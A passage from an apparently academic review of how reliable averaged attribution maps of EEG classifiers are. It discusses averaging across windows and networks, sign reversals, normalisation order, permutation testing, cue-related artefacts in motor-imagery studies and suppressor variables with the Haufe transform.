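Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026), in *Aggregating XAI-based explanations to identify spectral–spatial patterns*, tested averaging on recordings that contain no event. They used eyes-closed EEG from 35 people with Alzheimer's disease and 28 healthy controls, who were seated. Time points in such windows have no fixed meaning, but they converted each 30-second window into a power spectrum before classifying it. The network's input and attribution maps both had one axis for the 19 electrodes and another for 53 frequencies from 4 to 30 Hz. The pattern they recovered shows which electrodes and frequencies mattered, but not when.

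They divided the people into seven groups, each with five patients and four controls, and trained seven networks, leaving out one group each time. On average, the networks classified 85.6% of windows from unseen people correctly. To explain the networks, Rejer and colleagues used averagedLIME. It computes a LIME map for every window and averages the maps within each class, giving more weight to windows that the network classified with confidence:

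$$G_c=\frac{\sum_i p_i L_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the map of window i and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to its class.

The single maps must have been very noisy. LIME had to estimate a score for each of 1,007 combinations of electrode and frequency from only 2,000 altered versions of the window, or about two outputs per score. But each network's training data contained 1,560 windows from patients and 1,248 from controls, and averaging over so many windows removed almost all of this noise. When Rejer and colleagues used only 1,000 altered versions, the average map of the most accurate network correlated with the original at 0.996 for patients and 0.978 for controls. (If both runs started from the same random numbers, these figures are somewhat too high.)

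Agreement between the seven networks was lower. Their average maps had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.70 for patients and 0.52 for controls. The top 10% of points in two patient maps had a Jaccard index of 0.47, so roughly 64% of each map's top points were also in the other's. For controls, the index was 0.30, or about 46%. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.05. As the variance formula predicts when R = 1, averaging over more than a thousand windows made the map of one network almost perfectly repeatable, but maps of different networks still differed considerably.

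Even 0.70 probably overestimates how well a new study would agree, because any two networks shared 45 of their 54 training participants. The most accurate network's map was an average over its training windows. If the other maps were made the same way, any two of them also shared five-sixths of their participants. Training two networks on separate groups would be a harder test, but each could then learn from only about 30 people.

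Another comparison applied the most accurate network to different people. The map averaged over training participants correlated with the map for the nine unseen people at 0.90 for patients and 0.51 for controls. Rejer and colleagues suggest that the controls' maps agree less because healthy people vary more. That may be true, but the unseen group had only four controls. The researchers also chose this network because its unseen group's windows were the easiest to classify, at 95.8% correct, so the other six groups might agree less well with their training maps.

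Rejer and colleagues did not measure how much averaging improved agreement between networks. They show five single maps from each class, which look very different from one another, but they calculated agreement between folds only for the averages. Correlating different networks' maps of the same window would provide the missing comparison. They also interpret the map from the single best network, although averaging the seven networks' maps would have reduced the quirks of each with no extra work.

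Changing the size of the patches that LIME switches on and off had a larger effect than the choice of fold. The correlation with the original average map fell to 0.80 for larger patches and to between 0.42 and 0.46 for smaller ones. Averaging can't remove this effect, because every map in the average uses the same patch size.

The recovered pattern also does not show how the disease changes the EEG. In the patients' map, the alpha band at the back of the head had high scores, yet the patients had less alpha activity than the controls. Over the whole table, the difference between the two classes' attributions correlated at −0.40 with the difference in power. Rejer and colleagues therefore interpret the map together with the average spectra.

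Ma and colleagues used the same public Alzheimer's recordings. Their average saliency map for patients emphasised a left frontal electrode and the right side of the back of the head. Rejer and colleagues also found high scores at the back of the head, but their beta-band scores were highest over the left temporal area. The two studies used different inputs, networks and attribution methods. Without knowing how much Ma and colleagues' maps varied between folds, one cannot tell whether the remaining differences are larger than retraining alone would produce.

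### The same pattern with the opposite sign

Averaging over networks can also erase a pattern that all of them share, if its signs are reversed in some of them. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used LRP to explain LaBraM, a large pretrained EEG network. They prepared it in three ways for each of their main tasks and trained each version five times. For each run, they summed the attributions over all test windows and time points to get one score per electrode. Several runs on the same task gave almost identical maps except that every sign was reversed.

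If a pattern has one sign in three of five runs and the opposite sign in the other two, averaging the signed scores keeps only a fifth of its strength. If the runs split evenly, the pattern cancels out. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore compared the absolute values of the scores.

The reversals probably come from averaging across windows. The network has a single output, which is positive for, say, high arousal and negative for low arousal. Suppose an electrode contributes +2 whenever the network predicts "high" and −2 whenever it predicts "low". If the network predicts "high" for 55% of windows, the average contribution is +0.2. If another run predicts "high" for only 45%, the average is −0.2. Both runs use the electrode in the same way, but its sign in the averaged map depends on which class the network predicts slightly more often.

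Taking absolute values after averaging the windows makes these two runs agree, but the electrode's score is still only 0.2. Reversing the sign of each map from a "low" answer before averaging is better, because every map then shows the evidence for the network's answer. The electrode then scores 2 in both runs, and evidence against the answer stays negative.

Reversing the sign of any map that correlates negatively with a reference map would make even unrelated maps agree a little. With 64 independent electrodes, choosing the better sign gives an average correlation of about 0.10 by chance. The real figure would be higher because neighbouring electrodes are not independent. The maps used for the null distribution need to be reversed by the same rule.

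### What the average leaves out

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also tested how well an average map explains single decisions. They used their best network for distinguishing left-hand from right-hand movements, real and imagined. For each of 596 test windows, they replaced the signals of the highest-ranked electrodes with a constant value in ten steps and measured how far the output moved towards the opposite answer. The average score was 0.80 when each window's own LRP map determined the order, 0.39 with one fixed order taken from the aggregate map, and 0.05 with a random order.

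The aggregate therefore contains information about what the network uses. Its effect relative to random order was about 45% as large as that of the individual maps. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.82 for the aggregate, so the fixed order had little effect in many windows.

The treatment of signs may explain part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.39. The individual maps ranked electrodes by their evidence for the network's answer, but the aggregate ranked them by absolute score. An electrode with strong evidence against the answer could therefore rank high in the aggregate, and removing it would push the output toward that answer rather than away from it. Matching the maps' signs to the answers before averaging would make the comparison fairer. The test also covers only one network, chosen because it performed best.

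In the same task, averaging more runs would not give a representative map, because successful and unsuccessful runs emphasised different electrodes. Only two of the five runs that fine-tuned the whole pretrained network classified data from new people well, with accuracies above 70%. Their maps emphasised electrodes at the sides and front of the head. The maps of the unsuccessful runs emphasised electrodes near the eyes, probably because people's eyes moved towards the cue on the screen. An average over all five runs would show both areas and would not accurately describe either group of networks.

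The variance formula assumes that the networks' maps vary around one common pattern, and that assumption is clearly wrong here. Before averaging over networks, a researcher should check the correlations between their maps and each network's accuracy. Runs with near-chance accuracy belong in a separate average.

### Normalise first or average first?

People with larger attributions have more influence on a plain average, so many researchers normalise the maps before averaging, for example by dividing each by its largest score.

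Mortier, Turkeš and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Targets and Distractors in an Audiovisual Attention Task*, averaged each person's saliency maps, normalised the 42 averages, and then averaged those. The participants had to remember black digits and ignore dark grey ones. The final map was strongest over the back of the head, between 200 and 300 ms after a digit appeared. Each person's map came from an EEGNet trained on the other 41 people, so the final map averages across networks as well as people, although any two networks shared 40 of their 41 training participants.

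The order of averaging and normalising matters, because normalising each trial first gives a trial with almost no attribution as much influence on the average as a trial with strong attribution. Suppose one person has two trials. The first map has a score of 10 at 300 ms, the second has a score of 1 at 500 ms, and all other scores are zero. Averaging the maps gives 5 at 300 ms and 0.5 at 500 ms, and dividing by the largest score then gives 1 and 0.1, so the main peak is at 300 ms. If each map is instead divided by its own largest score before averaging, the average has two equal peaks of 0.5.

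For this reason, the order that Mortier and colleagues chose is usually the better one.

However, normalising the personal averages can give more weight to noise from people who show no response. Suppose one person's average has a peak of 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, while another's has the same noise and no peak. Dividing by the largest score reduces the first person's noise to 0.1. The second person's largest score is just noise, perhaps 3.5, so dividing by it reduces their noise only to about 0.29. The second person therefore adds almost three times as much noise to the group map as the first. A paper could show the average with and without normalisation, so that readers can see whether the peak depends on it.

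### Testing a group map

To claim that a peak exists in people generally, a researcher has to test it across people, using one map per person averaged over trials and networks.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used training runs as the units instead. In their arousal data, they compared each electrode's 15 absolute scores, one per run, with the 885 scores of the other 59 electrodes. Fifteen electrodes were significant, several with p < 0.001. This is evidence that repeated training leads to the same electrodes. But every run used the same test set of only eight people, so the p-values don't indicate whether other people would give the same map. More runs would lower the p-values even if no participants were added.

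A sign-reversal permutation test is well suited to maps from different people. The researcher first subtracts a baseline from each person's temporal profile. This baseline is the score expected if no moment were special, such as the person's own average over time. If the group has no real peak, a positive difference at any moment is as likely as a negative one. The researcher therefore reverses the sign of the whole profile for some randomly chosen people, which preserves each profile's smoothness, and calculates the group's t-value at every time point.

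The computer records the largest t-value over the whole window and repeats the procedure several thousand times. A peak in the real data is significant at the 5% level if its t-value exceeds 95% of these maxima. This corrects for testing every time point. Without it, 250 time points would give 12 or 13 false positives on average. The number of people limits how small the p-value can be. With five people, there are only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031.

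Duan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Neural Responses to Self-Name Stimuli Relative to Tone and Reversed Speech*, used a procedure close to this one. In one of three experiments, 38 people heard their own name among unfamiliar names. The researchers trained EEGNet to distinguish own-name trials from unfamiliar-name trials and computed integrated gradients for the own-name trials it classified correctly. For each 50 ms window between 50 and 450 ms after the sound began, they used a permutation test across people to compare attributions at each electrode with the scalp average. Attributions were strong from 150 ms onwards and largest between 200 and 400 ms, at frontal, central and parietal electrodes.

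The test rightly treats people as the units of analysis, but it corrects only for the number of electrodes, not for the number of windows. With eight independent windows and no real effects, each window would have up to a 5% chance of at least one false positive, and the chance of a false positive in at least one window would be up to 34%.

More importantly, the test only compares electrodes with each other at the same moment. An electrode that is significant at 250 ms contributed more than the others did at that moment, but not necessarily more than it did at 100 ms. The claim that attributions peaked between 200 and 400 ms is therefore based on looking at the maps. The researchers could test it by calculating the difference in attribution between that interval and the rest of the window for each of the 38 people, then running a test on those differences.

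Their analysis of the brain signals themselves was stricter. They estimated activity on the surface of the cortex and looked for clusters of neighbouring places and times, using a permutation test that corrected for multiple comparisons across both. They could have applied the same kind of test to the attribution maps, although a significant cluster would show only that there is an effect somewhere within it, not exactly when the effect starts or ends.

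### When people share a network

Tests across people usually assume that the maps are independent, but maps produced by the same network are not. Duan and colleagues randomly split 38 participants into 27 for training and 11 for testing, and did this five times. They describe the results as 55 independent test observations. But five such draws would be expected to include only about 31 different people, many of them more than once, and the 11 people in each test set shared a network.

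Suppose one network produces maps for 40 people, and consider time points where the common pattern is zero. At each of these points, the network's quirks still shift everyone's score in the same direction. A t-test across people cannot distinguish this shift from a shared response, because it estimates its error from the differences between people, which do not include the network's quirks. With S = M = 1 and E = 4 in the variance formula, the t-values would be about three times as spread out as the test assumes, and about half of these time points would be significant at the 5% level.

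The permutation test has the same problem. It correctly shows that this network gives those moments more weight in most people, but the result is wrong if taken as a claim about what another network would use, or about the brain. Averaging each person's map over ten networks reduces the share of false positives to about 30%, which is still far too high. Averaging also makes the test across people more sensitive, so it picks up smaller quirks.

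One safeguard is to average the maps over people, giving one map per network, and test whether the peak is consistent across networks as well as across people. With ten independently trained networks, the test across networks alone would give false positives at about 7% of the time points in the example. Accepting only peaks that pass both tests protects against unusual networks and unusual people. The protection is weaker for networks trained on overlapping folds, because one participant with a strange recording can influence nearly all of them.

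Error bars over folds need the same caution. Rejer and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.07 for the correlations between their patient maps. The 21 pairs of networks are not independent, so dividing 0.07 by the square root of 21 would greatly underestimate the standard error.

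## Can a map be stable and still mislead?

Attribution maps can agree almost perfectly across seeds, folds and people and still misrepresent brain activity. The maps may mostly reflect the shape of the recording, every network may have learned the same artefact, or the networks may use a channel only to cancel noise. In each case, averaging more maps makes the misleading pattern look more certain.

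### Maps that hardly depend on training

A researcher can test whether a map depends on training by destroying what the network has learned and computing the map again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this with image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, they gradually replaced the trained weights with random numbers, as Arends and colleagues later did for ECGs. In the other, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. A map that barely changes in the second test can't be evidence about how the images relate to the classes.

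Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, but almost no change appeared in those from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images that looked much like the maps from the two guided methods.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between signed maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute maps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture. The input is a factor in both methods' scores, so its shape remains visible. Similarly, if a blink in an EEG recording reaches 100 microvolts and the rest only 10, the blink will probably dominate the absolute map whatever the seed or fold.

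A network's design can also create patterns in its attribution maps. Trocellier and colleagues applied three attribution methods to REVE's classification of imagined movements, and all three gave temporal profiles with peaks about one second apart. They suggest this may be because REVE processes EEG in one-second segments. Starting the window 300 ms later would test this, because peaks caused by the segments would stay at the same times within the window, while peaks caused by a response to the cue would appear 300 ms earlier in it.

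In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that randomising the weights is a poor way to rank attribution methods. A map made of fresh random noise changes completely each time, so it gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which may explain some of their success on this test.

A faithful map should sometimes stay similar after some of a network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers ignore part of the input, randomising the layers above them cannot make the network respond to it. Large signals also tend to stay important. If one input to a unit is ten times as large as another, random normal weights give the larger one the bigger contribution about 94% of the time. In ResNet-34, an image network with connections that bypass some layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer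 were clearly correlated, so the maps should have been similar too.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring patches of images. By this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP were more faithful than plain gradients, even though guided backpropagation did worse under randomisation. The researchers recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether the map changes.

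This criticism changes how to read the ECG study by Arends and colleagues. SmoothGrad's maps agreed best between seeds, yet their correlation never fell to zero when the network's weights were randomised. SmoothGrad may be working correctly, since a network with random weights could also respond most strongly to the tallest part of the heartbeat. But a pattern that appears without training cannot show where the diagnosis is visible, even if the map is faithful to the network.

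A researcher can estimate how much of the agreement between seeds does not depend on training. Suppose maps from two trained networks correlate at 0.8, and maps from a trained and an untrained network correlate at 0.6. If the part that needs no training makes up the same share of trained and untrained maps, it accounts for three-quarters of the agreement between the trained networks.

### The same artefact in every fold

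In experiments on imagined movement, people often follow an arrow whose direction indicates which hand to imagine moving, so the direction matches the class label. A network can then classify every trial correctly from the brain's response to the arrow. Cross-validation will not reveal this, because the test data contain that response too.

Trocellier and colleagues measured how much this matters in two datasets, one with 85 people and 27 electrodes and the other with 54 people and 62 electrodes. In each, they compared windows starting when the arrow appeared with equally long windows starting half a second later. They trained REVE and DeepConvNet, a convolutional network with about 283,000 weights, and tested them on people left out of training.

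They also tried a standard method, CSP+LDA. Common spatial patterns (CSP) finds combinations of electrodes whose signal varies strongly for one hand and weakly for the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then classifies the trial from the average power of those combinations. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method gained or lost when the window included the arrow's onset.

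| Classifier | Tested on | 85-person dataset | 54-person dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | new people | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE | new people | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| CSP+LDA | new people | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| CSP+LDA | the same person | −0.1 | −2.6 |

All the differences except −0.1 were statistically significant. Both networks therefore gained from the arrow, and the standard method did not.

The channel profiles suggest why. In the 85-person dataset, the parietal electrodes P3 and P4 received 18.2% and 12.0% of DeepConvNet's attribution when the window included the arrow's onset. An even spread would give each electrode 3.7%. With the later window, C3 and C4, over the motor cortex, received the most attribution, at 10.2% and 13.0%. The early peak at 0.19 seconds also disappeared, and no time point received more than about 0.19% of the attribution. We would expect this if the network relied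 on a sustained change in the motor rhythm.

In the 54-person dataset, REVE's profile had a peak at 0.2–0.3 seconds. With the later window, this peak disappeared and both networks gave more weight to the area around C3 and C4. Saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produced similar profiles. The early parietal peak in the 85-person dataset therefore appeared with two architectures and three attribution methods, in averages over 85 folds, but was unrelated to imagined movement.

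Trocellier and colleagues checked this interpretation without a network, by averaging the EEG. In the 85-person dataset, left and right arrows evoked clearly different visual responses at about 0.2 seconds, which matches the peak in the map. People whose accuracy depended more on the arrow's onset also had more distinct responses to the two arrows. The match is looser in the 54-person dataset, where the responses differed most at about 0.1 seconds, earlier than REVE's peak.

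Linear classifiers, like deep networks, can be biased by visual cues. CSP+LDA received only frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz and averaged power over the whole window, which removed most of any slow, brief response to the arrow before classification. Even so, CSP picked out parietal activity in a few people. Trocellier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a linear classifier that kept the time course of the signal distinguished left from right visual cues with 88.75% accuracy.

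Removing the suspicious channels (P3, Pz and P4) did not solve the problem. DeepConvNet still reached 84.3% accuracy when the window included the arrow's onset and 75.1% when it did not. The advantage shrank only from 12.6 points to 9.2, probably because the visual response spreads through the head to other electrodes. Removing a channel can show that a network relies on it, but good accuracy afterwards does not show that the artefact is gone.

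Starting the window later worked better but may not have fully solved the problem. In the 85-person dataset, the arrow stayed on the screen for 1.25 seconds, so the later window still included its last 0.75 seconds. People may keep looking towards the arrow, and eye movements could plausibly explain why some runs of LaBraM gave high scores to electrodes near the eyes. A more direct test would be to show the same arrows to people who have been asked to imagine nothing. If the trained network can still distinguish left from right, it is using the response to the arrow.

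Testing at another site helps if the artefact is local, such as interference from one laboratory's equipment. It would not have helped here, since both datasets used arrows. The second site has to differ in the suspected cause, for example by using spoken instructions instead of arrows.

Training a classifier only on a window from before the cue can reveal other problems. People don't yet know which hand to imagine moving, so the classifier should perform at chance. If it does better, it may be using the trial order or a slow drift in the recording to predict the class. This test wouldn't detect reliance on a response to the arrow, because that response starts only after the arrow appears.

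Researchers can also control an artefact during the recording. Yao, Salamanca González and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-Based Visual Attention Decoding*, a study of how EEG follows motion in videos. In earlier work with free viewing, gaze data alone had identified what people were attending to about as well as EEG had. The team therefore asked 14 people to keep looking at a central cross and checked with an eye tracker that they did.

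The EEG still followed the motion, and attention affected how closely, which suggests that eye movements alone did not explain the earlier findings. But the EEG followed the motion less closely when the video was further from the cross. Controlling for eye movements had therefore exposed another confound, since a weaker response could mean either less attention or a greater distance from the centre of gaze.

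### A channel that carries only noise

A map can mislead even if the network has learned no artefact. Suppose a parietal electrode records $x_1=s+n$, where $s$ is a brain signal equal to 1 for targets and −1 for other pictures, and $n$ is noise from the eyes. An electrode near the eyes records only the noise, $x_2=n$. The signal and the noise are independent, each with variance 1.

If the noise is normally distributed and the classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only $x_2$ does no better than chance, at 50%. But $x_1-x_2=s$, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) is always right. Its saliency map gives both electrodes the same score, although the second carries no information about the class. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

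The map is faithful because the classifier needs $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%, and shuffling it between trials lowers accuracy to 76%. The map is also perfectly stable, since every fold gives the same best weights. But it would be wrong to conclude from the map that the brain signal reaches the second electrode.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The Haufe transform, which Tian and Zalesky used on brain scans, turns a filter into a pattern. For a linear classifier with one output, it multiplies the weights $w$ by the covariance matrix of the data and divides by the variance of the output:

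$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)},\qquad \Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output here is $s$, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The pattern correctly places the signal only in the first channel.

Even the highest score can belong to a channel without class information. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives such a channel twice the weight of the informative one. A suppressor gets less weight if it is itself noisy. If $x_2$ also contains independent noise with a variance of 9, its best weight is a tenth as large as that of $x_1$.

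Suppressors can also distort a temporal profile. If a slow drift affects the recording both before and after a stimulus, a classifier can remove the drift by subtracting the earlier activity from the later. The map then has high scores before the stimulus, which a reader might mistake for anticipation. A classifier trained only on the earlier interval would perform at chance, showing that the interval contains no information about the class.

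Haufe and colleagues tested the transformation on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. The signal appeared in two corners of a square grid, and a much stronger source of noise appeared in one of those corners and in a third. All the classifiers gave large weights to the third corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that a statistical test would have found them significant. The original weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the classifier, while the transformed weights correlated at 0.96 to 0.99.

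The transformed weights also varied less between datasets than the original ones. So stability is some evidence for a pattern, but the weights in the third corner show that it is not enough on its own.

### What the transformation can and cannot correct

The transformation is exact for linear models, in that only one pattern leaves the remaining noise uncorrelated with the output. Whether this pattern is that of the brain signal depends on how well the classifier extracts the signal. Suppose poor training or a penalty on large weights gives weights of (1, −0.5) instead of (1, −1). The output is then $s+0.5n$ and the pattern is (1.2, 0.4), which wrongly suggests that the electrode near the eyes contains some signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

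The transformation also cannot remove an artefact that is related to the class. If people press a button for every target, activity from the press varies with the classifier's output and appears in the pattern. The response to the arrow would remain for the same reason.

The pattern also no longer shows what the model uses. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. If a third electrode also recorded $s$ but the classifier gave it a weight of zero, the pattern would be (1, 0, 1). The third entry would correctly show that the electrode records $s$, even though the classifier ignores that electrode. A paper should therefore show both the weights and the pattern and identify which one supports each claim.

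Before removing a channel because it looks like an artefact, a researcher should find out how the network uses it. High scores near the eyes could mean that the network uses eye movements to identify the class or that it subtracts them from other channels. For this reason, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that experts can't reject a model just because its map contradicts what they know. Training a classifier on the eye channels alone can help distinguish the two cases. If it performs above chance, the channels contain information about the class; otherwise, they may be suppressors.

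### Suppressors in attribution maps of networks

Many attribution methods developed for networks fail even in the linear case. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-channel problem like the one above, but with an adjustable correlation between the noise in the two channels. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual Shapley values all gave the suppressor a nonzero score unless the correlation was zero. Two common tests of faithfulness, deleting a channel and shuffling its values, did the same.

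Shapley values that account for correlations between inputs do not solve the problem either. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors in causal terms. Both the signal and the noise influence $x_1$, so $x_2$ becomes informative once $x_1$ is known. For example, if $x_1=2$, the noise must be 1 or 3, so $x_2=3$ implies that $s=-1$. In a trial with $s=1$ and $n=-1.5$, these Shapley values assign 0.73 of the output to the suppressor and 0.27 to the electrode with the signal.

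Wilming and colleagues found some methods that assign the suppressor exactly zero importance, including the transformation by Haufe and colleagues. These methods all use the correlations in the training data. However, the proofs cover only a linear problem, and a network may combine channels in ways that covariance does not capture. If a network responds to the strength of a rhythm whose phase varies randomly, its output has zero covariance with the voltage at every time point. The transformation would then return a pattern of zeros, even though the network depends entirely on the rhythm. For imagined movement, the transformation would at least have to be applied to the rhythm's power instead of the raw voltage.

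Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show how a suppressor arises in a nonlinear problem. Two independent signals determine the class, which is positive when their signs match and negative when they differ. The channels are

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d,$$

and the best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. The derivative of this product with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, which is almost never zero, so a saliency map highlights a channel that contains only noise.

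Testing one channel at a time would not expose the suppressor here, because the class depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, and each alone also gives chance accuracy. One has to compare groups of channels. The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ allows better than chance accuracy, but $x_3$ paired with either of them does not.

Their remedy, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model near the recording being explained, as LIME does. It then measures how each channel varies with that model's output among similar training examples. In the three-channel problem, this reduced the suppressor's score almost to zero. But the neighbourhood has to be wide enough to preserve the correlation between channels. In a very narrow one, the channels vary almost independently, and the method returns the linear model's weights, including the suppressor's.

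PatternLocal generally did better than other attribution methods on nonlinear tasks in artificial images. But when shapes could move and rotate against smooth background noise, simple edge filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to match the known answers, which isn't possible with real EEG recordings. They note that PatternLocal assumes some alignment between examples, so time-locked windows suit it better than resting recordings.

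### Planting a known signal

A planted signal can test for suppressors and for effects of the network's design at once. In P300 data, a researcher could take only the non-target trials, divide them randomly into two classes and add a small wave at 300 ms to a few parietal electrodes in one class. The rest of each recording stays real, including the correlations between electrodes that create suppressors. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes how correlated background noise turns uninformative pixels into suppressors, and EEG noise is strongly correlated in space and time.

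The researcher then trains the network and computes the map as usual. Apart from chance differences, the classes differ only in the planted wave, so high scores elsewhere cannot reflect information about the class. Moving the wave to 600 ms should move the peak. Leaving the wave out shows which peaks the network and the attribution method produce without it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used simulated data with a known signal in this way, and most of the attribution methods highlighted suppressors. A wave added to real recordings should vary in timing and strength from trial to trial, and be weak enough that the network is about as accurate as it is on the real task. Otherwise the test is too easy. A good result shows only that the analysis can find this kind of signal, and does not rule out an artefact, such as the button press, in the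 original experiment.
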